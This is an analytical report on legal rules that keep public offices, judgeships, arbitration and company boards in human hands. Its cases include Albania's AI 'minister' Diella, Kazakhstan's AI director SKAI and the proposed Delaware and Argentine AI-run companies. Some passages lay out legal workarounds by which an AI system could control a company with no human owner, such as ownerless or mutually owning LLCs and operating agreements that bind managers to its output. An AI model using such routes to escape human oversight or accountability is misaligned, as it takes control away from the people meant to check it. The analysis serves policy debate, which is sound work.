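Colombia had a similar candidacy in March 2026. Gaitana IA ran for seats reserved for Indigenous people in both houses of Congress, and voters could choose the name "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI, on the ballot. Colombian law does not let non-humans register as candidates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*, so Carlos Redondo Rincón, an engineer, registered for the Senate and Luz Rincón, a sociologist, for the House. Members of an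 online platform would vote yes or no on each bill, and Gaitana's representatives would vote with the majority.

Gaitana was in some ways less of an AI candidate than VIC. Its co-founder, Natalia Aase, told Acosta (2026, *‘Gaitana IA’*) that the system organises what its users say and does not generate positions. It was a digital version of the way her Indigenous community, the Senú, reaches agreement around a table. Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2 percent of those cast for the Indigenous seat.

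Officials in all three countries identified the human behind each candidacy, applied the usual conditions to that person and ignored the software. The eligibility rules therefore formally kept AI systems out of office, although none of these systems had come close to winning a seat.

The poor results are only weak evidence that voters would refuse to be governed by AI. Unknown independents usually lose anyway. At the 2024 British election, 452 of the 459 independents failed to win a seat, according to Beyond the Vote. VIC used a 2024 chatbot, and a much more capable system with the backing of a large party might do far better.

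### Diella in Albania

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". He did not need voters' approval to do this. Diella, which has the face and voice of a woman in traditional dress, had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website.

The legal documents gave Diella a smaller role than the announcement did. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree. In AI World's translation, the decree's second article adds that Rama "also exercises the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. A decree of 15 September appointed the 16-member cabinet, which DW notes did not include Diella. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement broke the constitution, he did not call Diella's role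 a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

Albania's constitution lets anyone who could be elected to parliament become a minister, and members of parliament must be adult citizens, so Diella would plainly not qualify. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike the relevant wording from both decrees, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in law.

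On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. Its announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full, considers three powers under which the court might have reviewed the decrees, and finds that none of them applied:

- The court can review general rules, but it found that this wording affected only Rama, by giving him a responsibility.
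- It can settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers, but the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute and had not suffered directly from one.
- It can decide whether a minister or other constitutional office-holder is eligible, but it found no office-holder whose eligibility it could examine.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which the court calls Diella an AI program and not a natural person with legal capacity, so the eligibility rules do not apply to it. Diella is also not a ministry, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. The court described it as a tool for processing data in public procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the wording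 as unconstitutional.

The court held that there was no appointment to examine because Diella is not a person. If Rama had made a 15-year-old a minister, the court could have examined whether the appointment was lawful. This reasoning has the strange result that the eligibility rule is harder to use against something that more clearly falls outside it. Under it, a government can call a program a minister and give it a minister's work without having to meet the condition that ministers be adult citizens.

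The court did set one limit that could matter more than the title. It said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. If Albanian officials and lower courts follow this, Diella has no formal authority despite its title, and every tender decision it influences still legally belongs to a human official or public body, which has to answer for it. The ruling does not deal with how far Diella's recommendations settle the outcome in practice.

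The decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, has sued in an administrative court to stop that use and is seeking €1 million in damages. DW lists the defendants as Rama, the Council of Ministers, the state's information technology agency and a private company. Diella is not among them, as one would expect of something without legal personhood.

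### Why appointed posts are easier to open

To win an elected seat, an AI system would have to meet written conditions, which an official checks for each candidate before the ballot papers are printed, and then be chosen by the voters. An appointed post may require only one leader's decision, and there are often fewer legal barriers.

The US Constitution sets no age, citizenship or residence condition for cabinet secretaries, though the Senate has to confirm them and ordinary statutes impose some conditions. Federal personnel law defines an officer as an "individual", which the Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) ordinarily means a human being. Congress could change that definition with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, whereas changing the conditions for members of Congress would require a constitutional amendment. In Britain, only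 convention requires ministers to sit in Parliament, and prime ministers have sometimes departed from it. Patrick Gordon Walker, for example, was foreign secretary for three months in 1964 and 1965 without a seat in either house.

A government can also give an AI system an appointed post gradually. Diella went from website assistant to "minister" within a year, and a later decree could give it a budget or make its recommendations binding unless an official objects. It would be hard to say which step turned a tool into an office-holder. An election doesn't allow this kind of gradual change, because an AI system is either on the ballot as the candidate or not.

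Humans can take back an appointed post more easily than an elected one. A prime minister can dismiss a minister at any time, and a parliament can remove the prime minister. An AI system in an elected seat would have a fixed term and could claim that the public had chosen it. Keeping elected offices human therefore matters more as a protection against AI, and these offices are also better guarded. An AI minister is less dangerous as long as humans hold the offices that appoint and dismiss it and the ministry can still function without it.

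Some legislators have noticed AI candidates, but the recent American bills closest to the subject do not name public office. The sponsors of a Tennessee bill to exclude AI from the legal definition of "person" cite the candidacies in Wyoming and abroad among their reasons, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs*. Such a law would strengthen any eligibility rule that depends on the word "person".

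A bill before the Ohio General Assembly would void the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity". Ohio's cities are municipal corporations, so a court might read those words broadly enough to cover a mayor, though the drafters were probably thinking of businesses. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a proposed constitutional amendment that concerns AI and speech, not public office.

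None of these bills would have changed the outcome in Albania, where the court already agreed that Diella is not a person. A rule that every minister must be a natural person would not have changed it either, because the court found that Diella is not a minister. A law meant to stop similar systems would have to regulate the work they do rather than the title they hold. For example, it could make a public contract void unless a named official had decided to award it, and let losing bidders sue if no official had done so.

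## Judges and arbitrators

Some recent court rules regulate the work of judging rather than the title of judge. Italy and the Philippines, for example, now reserve both the judgment and the reasoning behind it for humans. Older constitutions often reserve neither explicitly. Many disputes also never reach a court, because the parties have agreed to let someone else decide them.

### What makes someone a judge

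A judge's power comes from an appointment, so a law professor who understands a case better than the judge still can't issue a ruling that binds the parties. In the US federal courts, the president nominates a candidate, the Senate votes to confirm them, and the new judge swears an oath to administer justice impartially.

Article III of the US Constitution, which covers the federal courts, sets no minimum age for judges and does not require them to be citizens or hold a law degree. It bars Congress from cutting their salaries and lets them serve "during good Behaviour", which in practice means until they die, retire or are convicted in an impeachment trial. The drafters plainly had humans in mind, but they did not write that requirement into the text. The statute that defines a federal officer as an "individual" lists judges separately, so that word may not cover them. An AI system could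 produce the words of the oath, but a court might well hold that it cannot swear one. Apart from the oath, the only barriers to an AI federal judge are the shared assumption that judges are human and the fact that presidents have nominated only humans.

Relying on that assumption for long would be risky, because a bad appointment would be hard to undo. Albania's prime minister could drop Diella at any time, but removing a U.S. federal judge takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. An AI judge would also never die or need to retire.

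State rules are often tighter. California's constitution requires a judge to be a person who has belonged to the state bar for ten years or has already served as a judge. A retired judge concluded in the Daily Journal in August 2026 that judging in California is a job for humans, at least "for now". The caveat is sensible because the rule relies heavily on the conditions for joining the bar, which California could change without amending its constitution.

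None of these rules controls how a judge reaches a decision. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge for allegedly letting AI decide his case with no human deliberation, and a federal court dismissed the suit in August 2026. Judges are immune from such suits unless they acted outside their judicial role or clearly lacked jurisdiction, and issuing a ruling is a normal judicial act (Berman 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). The court never decided whether the judge had used AI, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*, and Berman saw no facts in the complaint to support the claim.

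Immunity protects even corrupt judges from lawsuits, so the ruling is not an endorsement of AI judging. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh pointed out that the man could have appealed or sought discipline against the judge. But an appeal court mostly considers whether a ruling was right. If an AI system wrote a sound judgment and a judge signed it unread, the losing side would have few grounds for appeal and probably no way of finding out what had happened.

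### What the newer rules reserve

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 goes further than a rule about appointments, because it reserves the steps of the reasoning for the magistrate as well as the final decision. Under Article 15, when a court uses AI, the magistrate must still make every decision about what the law means, how it applies, what the facts and evidence show, and what order to issue. AI may help with court administration and logistics, according to Orrick's *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025).

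Article 15 assumes that a magistrate is human without requiring it, so the human requirement still depends on Italy's rules for appointing magistrates. It also sets no penalty for a magistrate who ignores it, and does not specify what happens to the resulting judgment. A magistrate who skims an AI's draft and signs it has still formally made every decision the article lists.

The EU's AI Act restricts AI in courts less than people often suppose. Its list of banned practices does not mention automated judging. The European Union's *Recital 61* (2024) states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", and that AI may support judges but should not replace them. But recitals explain a law and create no duties. The binding text (European Union, 2024) classes AI as "high-risk" if it helps judges to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Courts may use high-risk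 systems that meet conditions such as human oversight.

Even software that drafts part of a judgment falls into this permitted category. The European Commission's example is a tool that finds similar past cases and prepares suggestions and text for the final decision. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in mid-2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, as CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on court efficiency, notes in its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026).

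Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, gives everyone the right to a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law", but it does not contain the word "human". In a 2020 case about Icelandic judges, the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. A lawyer could argue that only a human has moral integrity, but the court does not appear to have ruled on the question. Lack of independence may be a better objection to AI judges, since a tribunal is hardly independent if a private company can retrain it overnight, however good its decisions are.

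In February 2026, the Supreme Court of the Philippines adopted the most explicit of these rules. According to the Daily Guardian's *PHL Supreme Court adopts AI rules*, AI may never be the sole basis of a court's decision, and human decision-makers must do the legal reasoning and reach the final conclusions. The second requirement matters more, because a judge could satisfy the first by adding one sentence to a machine's analysis. However, the court issued the framework itself, so it can amend it without the legislature's approval.

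California's legislature dropped a much milder rule for judges. An early version of Senate Bill 574 would have required judges to disclose whether anyone had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. According to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), the final law only directs the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard. Under that standard, judges should check AI material for accuracy and consider disclosing its use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Los Angeles is testing an AI clerk for judges, and at least nine other states have their own pilots.

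### Estonia's "robot judge"

In March 2019, *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry wanted a robot judge. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* repeated that the system would decide claims under €7,000 and that the losing side could appeal to a human. Many discussions of AI in court say that Estonia built such a system.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the *Wired* article misleading and says the public sector had no such project, "or even an ambition" to start one.

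The ministry did plan to automate the payment-order procedure, a quick way for creditors to get an enforceable order when the debtor does not contest the debt. Court officials in a single department already handle these cases with software that generates and sends the documents. The ministry says these cases make up around half of all civil cases. The law firm Njord Law reports 45,566 payment-order cases and 33,658 other civil matters in 2020, which would make the share about 58 percent.

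Estonia's real plan is a better guide to what might happen elsewhere than the imaginary judge. If it went ahead, machines would process more than half of the country's civil cases without anyone appointing an AI system to any post. Most people would probably welcome this for undisputed debts. But a legislature could later extend it step by step to less routine cases, as Albania did with Diella's duties.

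CEPEJ's catalogue of 176 court technology tools, mostly European, contains no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision. But 33 of the 51 tools added in 2025 support decisions in some way, including a Bulgarian system that drafts judgments from case law selected by judges. CEPEJ says countries do not systematically collect data on how these tools affect the courts, so nobody knows how often judges depart from the drafts.

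### Arbitration

The parties to a contract can also agree to let an arbitrator, a private judge they choose, settle any dispute between them. The arbitrator's decision, or *award*, is normally final. If the loser does not pay, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award. Courts in more than 170 countries will usually do so under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention.

Courts do not rehear a case before enforcing an arbitrator's award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, an American court can set an award aside only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes the law professor David Horton, who says that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning and doubts that one invented citation would overturn an award.

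Countries differ on whether an arbitrator must be human. Scotland allows only an individual to arbitrate, and France only a natural person, according to Clyde & Co's *AI and Arbitration* (2025). If a French contract names a company as arbitrator, the company may only organise the proceedings (Petroff Law Firm, *Article 1450 of the French Code of civil procedure*). The French rule applies to domestic arbitration (Lee, Dessault and colleagues, *International Arbitration 2025*, 2025), and the code does not extend it to international cases, which are often larger. England's statute only implies that an arbitrator must be human, for example by ending an arbitrator's authority "on his death".

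The American statute doesn't define an arbitrator. Amy Schmitz, another law professor, told Bloomberg that the Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include letting a machine decide. But she questions whether a court would enforce an award that no human had approved.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, has so far avoided that question. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that have two parties and need no live testimony (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence, then check the system's summary of them. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft,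 changes it if necessary and issues it. The AAA stresses in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that AI never decides a case alone.

There is little sign that the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator is being used. The AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said early in 2026 that requests had flooded in, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced a single award by March, partly because all parties must agree to use it. The published savings must therefore be projections or test results. An AAA fact sheet (2025) gives time savings of 20 to 25 percent and cost savings of at least 35 percent, while Bloomberg reports an AAA estimate that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40 to 50 percent.

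Part of any saving has to come from the human arbitrator doing less. An arbitrator who reads every document and works through the law afresh gives the parties a fully human decision, but the AI draft has then saved little. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also expects to extend its AI arbitrator to consumer and employment cases. Builders who dispute an invoice can choose whether to use it, but consumers and employees often accept arbitration through standard terms they have never read, and future terms could include consent to AI.

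From January 2027, California's SB 574 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The AAA opposed the bill, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought an early version would have kept the AI arbitrator out of California. Legislators later removed several of the stricter clauses, including one against letting AI replace the arbitrator's independent analysis. ComplexDiscovery notes that the text doesn't specify whether confirming a machine's draft counts as delegation, or what happens to an award if the arbitrator breaks the rule. Horton adds that federal law may override a state ban that goes too far, though a California Senate analysis found no conflict in a rule about how arbitrators use AI. Oddly, California has no statute against its own judges delegating to AI.

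A Canadian court has annulled an arbitration award over delegation to AI. In *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* (2026), an arbitrator rejected a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because it had missed a 90-day deadline, but the authorities central to his reasoning did not exist. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the court held that parties who pick an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision, and that this arbitrator had in effect delegated his authority. The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. It did not object to AI drafting itself, and the award might have stood if the arbitrator had checked his sources.

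The case is less reassuring than it first looks, because fake citations exposed the arbitrator. An arbitrator who relied just as heavily on a system that cited real cases would leave no such evidence. In the closest American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the claimant alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but a federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the allegation.

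### How much judges decide

Tax offices, benefits agencies and immigration authorities decide far more cases about people's legal rights than courts do, and most of the people affected never appeal. A human-only rule for judges does not cover these decisions. Since 2017, German law has let agencies issue decisions entirely by machine if a statute allows it and the agency has no discretion. Italy is stricter here too. Article 14 of its Law 132 keeps a person solely responsible for any administrative decision that involves AI.

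Arbitrators handle fewer cases than courts. JAMS's *Who Picks the Arbitrator* (2026) reports that JAMS, one of the AAA's main competitors, handled just over 28,000 matters in 2025, including mediations. American state courts receive tens of millions of cases a year, but many of those are traffic offences, and a single commercial arbitration can involve billions of dollars.

Judges also have more power than the number of cases they decide suggests. An arbitrator cannot jail anyone or seize a bank account, and people can usually challenge an agency's decision in court. Judges try crimes, and in many countries they can strike down laws. They also affect disputes that never reach them, since people who settle out of court bargain based on what they expect a judge would order. Reserving the role for humans keeps a human check on most official force, even where a machine made the first decision.

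That check would matter less between companies run by AI. Two such companies could agree in every contract that an AI system will settle their disputes, and leave a deposit with a third party that pays whoever wins. They would then not need a court to enforce the decision, and a growing part of the economy could operate under rules that no human judge had applied.

Such an agreement binds only the companies that made it. If one of their factories poisoned a river, people living downstream could still sue the company before a human judge because they never signed the agreement. Legislators can also return disputes to the courts. In 2022, Congress let people who allege sexual harassment or assault sue in court even if they had agreed to arbitrate, and it could do the same for disputes with individuals that a company wants a machine to decide.

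## Company directors and managers under existing law

A company's board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves mergers and large loans, and decides how much profit to pay out. If AI systems came to run most businesses, a rule that directors must be human would still leave people with the legal right to make these decisions. Delaware, the legal home of most of America's largest companies, has such a rule, and Britain has a weaker version. Both are easier to avoid than the rules on voting and elected office, because founders can choose a different kind of company or place these powers outside the board.

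### Why directors owe duties personally

Shareholders give their money to people they cannot watch closely, so the law makes each director personally responsible. Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, directors must use reasonable care and skill, avoid conflicts of interest, exercise independent judgment, and do what they believe in good faith will most help the company succeed. Directors who break these duties may have to compensate the company with their own money, and a court can ban people from running companies for up to 15 years.

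Such threats have little force against an AI system because it has no savings and its developer could release it again under another name. A company that serves as a director is an intermediate case. It can pay damages, but the employees who do the work may change from one meeting to the next.

Writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017), Stephen Bainbridge argues that the American rule requiring human directors prevents a useful experiment, which is letting a professional firm serve as a company's entire board. Such a firm could employ more specialists than a normal board has seats, and it might be better able to pay damages if it failed in its duties. If it relied on AI, shareholders could still sue the firm. This is a good argument about protecting shareholders, but it doesn't address how to keep power with humans.

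Even an all-human board is a weak protection for people in general, because directors owe their duties to the company. The British Act requires them to promote its success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", which normally means the shareholders, while having regard to employees, the community and the environment. If AI-run companies held most of the shares in a business, its human directors would be legally obliged to run it for those companies' benefit. A majority of shareholders can also dismiss a director, and in Delaware they usually don't have to give a reason. Voters have no such duty, and nobody can dismiss them for how they vote.

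### How human a board has to be

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". This excludes both AI systems and companies. But one human is enough for a business of any size, and the statute does not limit how many boards a person may join. Someone who sat on 1,000 boards and worked 2,000 hours a year would have two hours a year for each company.

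The requirement also covers only directors. Section 142, on officers such as the chief executive, does not repeat it. It does call an officer a "person", so an AI system without legal personhood would probably not qualify as an officer, but another company might.

A founder can also move power away from the board. Section 141(a) allows a corporation's founding document to give the board's powers to any "person or persons" it names, without requiring them to be natural persons. A separate part of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (2020) lets the shareholders of a *close corporation*, a type with few owners and no publicly offered shares, manage it themselves without a board. These shareholders can be companies. The law treats shareholders who manage the corporation this way as directors unless the context clearly requires otherwise, so a court might decide that they too must be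 human. It might equally decide that the exception is meant to let owners do without directors, and that the requirement therefore doesn't apply.

Before the *Companies Act 2006*, Britain did not restrict companies from serving as directors. Section 155 now requires at least one director to be a natural person, and the Act's official notes confirm that any legal person may fill the other seats. An AI system cannot be a director because it is not a legal person, but an AI-run company could be one if British law recognised it as a company. On a board of five, four such companies could outvote the only human on every decision.

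Parliament voted in 2015 to close most of this gap by adding section 156A, which allows only natural persons to become directors and makes any other appointment void. More than a decade later, the ban is still not in operation. According to the revised text of the Act, section 156A took effect in March 2024 only "for specified purposes". In *Companies House reform*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the timing of the restrictions unclear. Companies House, the British company registry, updated its publication *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* in August 2026. The transition plan in it describes the restrictions but gives no date for them.

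Even then, Companies House plans to exempt from the ban any British company whose own directors are all humans who have verified their identity. A company could therefore have another company as a director, but the second company's board would have to be entirely human. This would be a real improvement on the present rule, although the government designed it to expose criminals who hide behind companies, not to address AI.

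Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires every member of a company's management board and supervisory board to be a natural person with full legal capacity. The same condition applies to the managing directors of a GmbH, the form that most smaller German companies take. In the United States, by contrast, the smaller and more flexible form of company has no such requirement.

### The LLC gap

Most new American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), the form that Newark's developers used to collect votes. An LLC needs no board. Its *members* own it, and either they or one or more appointed *managers* run it. In many states, including Delaware, a manager can be any "person", which the statute defines to include corporations, trusts and other LLCs.

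If a founder wanted an AI system to run a chain of warehouses through a Delaware corporation, a human board would have to oversee the system. In an LLC, the founder could appoint a second LLC as manager, and a third to manage the second. The AI system cannot be the manager while the law does not treat it as a person or an entity, but the *operating agreement*, the contract that sets an LLC's internal rules, could require the manager to follow the system's output. Delaware also lets an operating agreement remove most of a manager's duties, but not the obligation of good faith and fair dealing. A human or company that merely passed on the system's decisions might then breach no duty.

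This arrangement still leaves human owners, who could usually change the agreement or dissolve the company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that even they might not be necessary. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder leaves, and nobody replaces them.
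4. The company continues to own property and make contracts, and the AI system continues to decide what it does.

In Bayern's argument, the company is the legal person and the AI system controls it through the agreement, so the system does not need to be a legal person itself.

The main obstacle is that LLC statutes commonly require a company to dissolve once it has had no members for a set time, often 90 days. Bayern answers that many rules in these statutes are defaults, and that in some states the operating agreement could extend or remove this time limit. A variant avoids the problem by using two LLCs, each the other's only member, so both always have a member even though no human owns any part of either.

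Critics of the argument, including the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, think that courts would refuse to read the statutes this way. An operating agreement is normally a contract among a company's members, so it is unclear who would be bound by it, or could enforce it, after the last member leaves. Legislatures made LLC rules flexible so that owners could arrange their own affairs, but that hardly shows that they also meant to allow companies with no owners. A court that disliked the result could dissolve the company, or treat the two-company version as a sham.

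Courts seem more likely to agree with the critics, because judges rarely adopt a surprising reading of a statute with very large consequences when a more ordinary one is available. But the outcome matters less than it might seem. A founder who worried about the law could stay on as a member with a thousandth of the profits and no say in management, or pay a friend to take that role. The company would then have a human member, and the AI system would have as much control as before.

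A company with no human members would mostly be useful to someone who wanted nobody to be held accountable. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who accepted Bayern's reading, warned in 2018 that criminals and terrorists could be among the first to benefit. Bills in Delaware and Argentina would let AI agents run companies openly, which would make Bayern's workaround largely unnecessary there.

### AI systems with a seat at the table

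Companies have announced AI board members since at least 2014, but a system announced as a board member may have no legal vote. That year Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed VITAL, a program that analysed biotechnology companies. News reports described VITAL as a director with an equal vote. It had no vote in law, because Hong Kong requires directors to be persons, and the firm later described it as an observer.

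VITAL may still have had some power. One of the firm's partners said the partners had agreed not to make an investment unless the program supported it. Such an agreement amounts to a veto over new investments, which the partners could give to a program without appointing it to any position and could take back whenever they liked.

Aiden Insight, an AI system at Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC), has no legal vote. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) reports that IHC's notice to the stock exchange created the post of AI "Board Observer". An observer attends meetings without being a director. Aiden follows the discussion, supplies data and suggests options, and the human directors decide.

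Kazakhstan's SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) is the difficult case. *First in the Region* (2025), by Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that built SKAI, presents it as an independent board member "with voting rights". Ospanov notes that the fund also formally told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that the government, the fund's sole shareholder, had elected SKAI as an independent director. That goes further than Albania did with Diella, which never appeared in the decree appointing the cabinet.

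The fund is the country's largest state-owned holding company, so a vote on its board matters. The directors set the price of new shares, decide the terms of large bond issues, and approve the purchase or sale of stakes of 10 percent or more in other companies. SKAI's designers gave it the board's decisions since 2008, the fund's rules and other documents to analyse. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, SKAI's first meeting was a review of the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025.

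Kazakh company law appears to forbid the appointment. Article 54 of the statute, in Adilet's translation, *On joint stock companies*, reads: "An individual only may be a member of the board of directors." The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov replies that this law determines who elects the directors, not who can be one. His reply is convincing, because if the power to elect overrode the eligibility rule, the government could also elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow.

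Kazakhstan nevertheless seems to count SKAI as a director. The stock exchange KASE put the board at "eight people" in May 2026, in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026). Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* listed seven humans and SKAI that August.

SKAI's vote, one of eight on the board, can change the outcome. Kazakh boards decide by simple majority, and a company's charter may give the chair a casting vote in a tie. Suppose the seven humans split four to three, with the chair among the three. The chair's side would normally lose, but if SKAI voted with it, the vote would be tied at four each, and a chair with a casting vote would win. The chair of this fund is the prime minister, whose government chose SKAI. SKAI also runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's own portfolio, so it is hard to see how it is independent.

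Directors may not transfer their functions to anyone else, and SKAI cannot sign a ballot when the board votes in writing. Ospanov suggests that if a staff member signs for SKAI, a court could treat that as a forbidden transfer. Ospanov advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

It is unclear who would bring such a case. The statute lets a shareholder challenge a board decision, but the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. A director who was absent or voted against the decision can also sue, but the government can remove that director. SKAI may therefore keep casting votes that the law does not recognise, because nobody with the right to object wants to. A political decision might remove SKAI sooner than a lawsuit would. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026)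 reports that the country is moving to overhaul the fund after a corruption scandal.

### Can the law look behind a human director?

A company that wanted AI to run it could appoint a human director who always did what the system recommended, without putting the AI on the board. Company law has long dealt with directors who act as fronts for somebody else, and it has two main responses.

Company law limits how much directors may hand over. They can take advice and leave daily business to managers, but they have to keep control of the important decisions. The investment bank Moelis had signed an agreement that gave its founder a veto over a long list of board decisions. Such agreements were common, but in 2024 the Delaware judge Laster held that the principle of board control prevailed over the practice. Within months, Delaware's legislature changed the law to permit many such agreements with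 shareholders. An AI-run company that bought shares in a business could ask for the same kind of veto, and the human directors could lawfully agree to it.

Delaware law also gives directors some reason to be careful with AI. It protects them from liability when they rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers and employees, or an outside expert they chose with reasonable care. The statute describes the expert as a "person", so a director who relied directly on a chatbot might not be protected. But the protection might well apply if an employee pasted the chatbot's answer into a report and presented it to the board.

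British directors have an explicit duty to exercise independent judgment, and a director who approved every AI recommendation unread would seem to break it. But directors do not breach this duty if they act in a way the company's constitution authorises, so shareholders could try to write the AI system into the constitution. The directors would still owe duties of care and good faith, but they owe them to the company, and shareholders who wanted AI to run it would be unlikely to sue.

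The other response is to treat the hidden controller as a director. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a *shadow director* as a person whose instructions a company's directors habitually follow. If a banned businessman runs a company by telling his nephew how to vote on its board, the businessman is a shadow director and owes directors' duties as far as they can apply to him. The company-law scholar Witney points out that a person does not become a shadow director just because directors seek their advice, and the Act exempts advice given in a professional capacity.

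An AI system cannot be a shadow director, however closely the board follows its instructions, because it is not a "person". For the same reason, it falls outside the Act's wider definition of a director, which covers "any person" who occupies the position under another name. The Albanian court's ruling on Diella had a similar result.

A court might still hold someone behind the system liable. If a dominant shareholder set the system's goals and the board routinely obeyed the system, a court could treat its instructions as the shareholder's. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is much less likely to be held liable, since it would not usually know that the company existed. If nobody controlled the system, only the human directors could be sued, and a director the owners had hired as a front might have little money.

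The law could impose a director's duties more easily on a company run by AI than on an AI system on its own. HMRC's *National Minimum Wage Manual* confirms that shadow directors can be companies as well as individuals, so a legally recognised company could owe those duties even if an AI agent made all its decisions. But the Companies Act 2006 does not impose directors' general duties on a parent company merely because its subsidiary's directors are used to following its instructions. An AI-run company could therefore avoid them by buying a majority of the shares in the company it instructs.

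## The Delaware and Argentine bills for companies run by AI

Delaware and Argentina are each considering a new type of company that an AI system could openly run. Delaware's *Artificial Intelligence Company* (AIC) would have an AI agent as its manager and a separate owner who could replace the agent. Argentina's *non-human corporation* could operate without human managers or owners. Delaware would still require the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human, but founders could avoid that rule by choosing the new form.

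### How an AIC would work

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not set up an LLC because of the "human touches" in existing rules, Government Technology reports. A state committee has since proposed a bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), in a draft dated 2 June. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it would impose a tax of $1,000 a year on every AIC.

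AICs would at first exist only inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some of the usual rules. The trial would last 30 months, and each test within it at most 24. The procedure has four steps:

1. A Delaware company applies to a committee. It describes the business, the risks to the public and how it would shut the AI agent down, and it lists any state laws it wants waived.
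2. The committee decides, normally within 30 days.
3. If the committee approves, the applicant forms the AIC, becomes its only owner (the *member*) and appoints an AI agent as *manager*.
4. Before dealing with another business, the AIC discloses that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it and that its owner has a liability shield.

An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether that included running a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but doubted that any company would try it.

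The committee would have ten voting members and could act with six votes. The governor would appoint four of them and the secretary of state two. The secretary would also chair the committee and vote, so the two officials would fill seven of the ten voting seats. Four legislators would attend without a vote. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions to a court.

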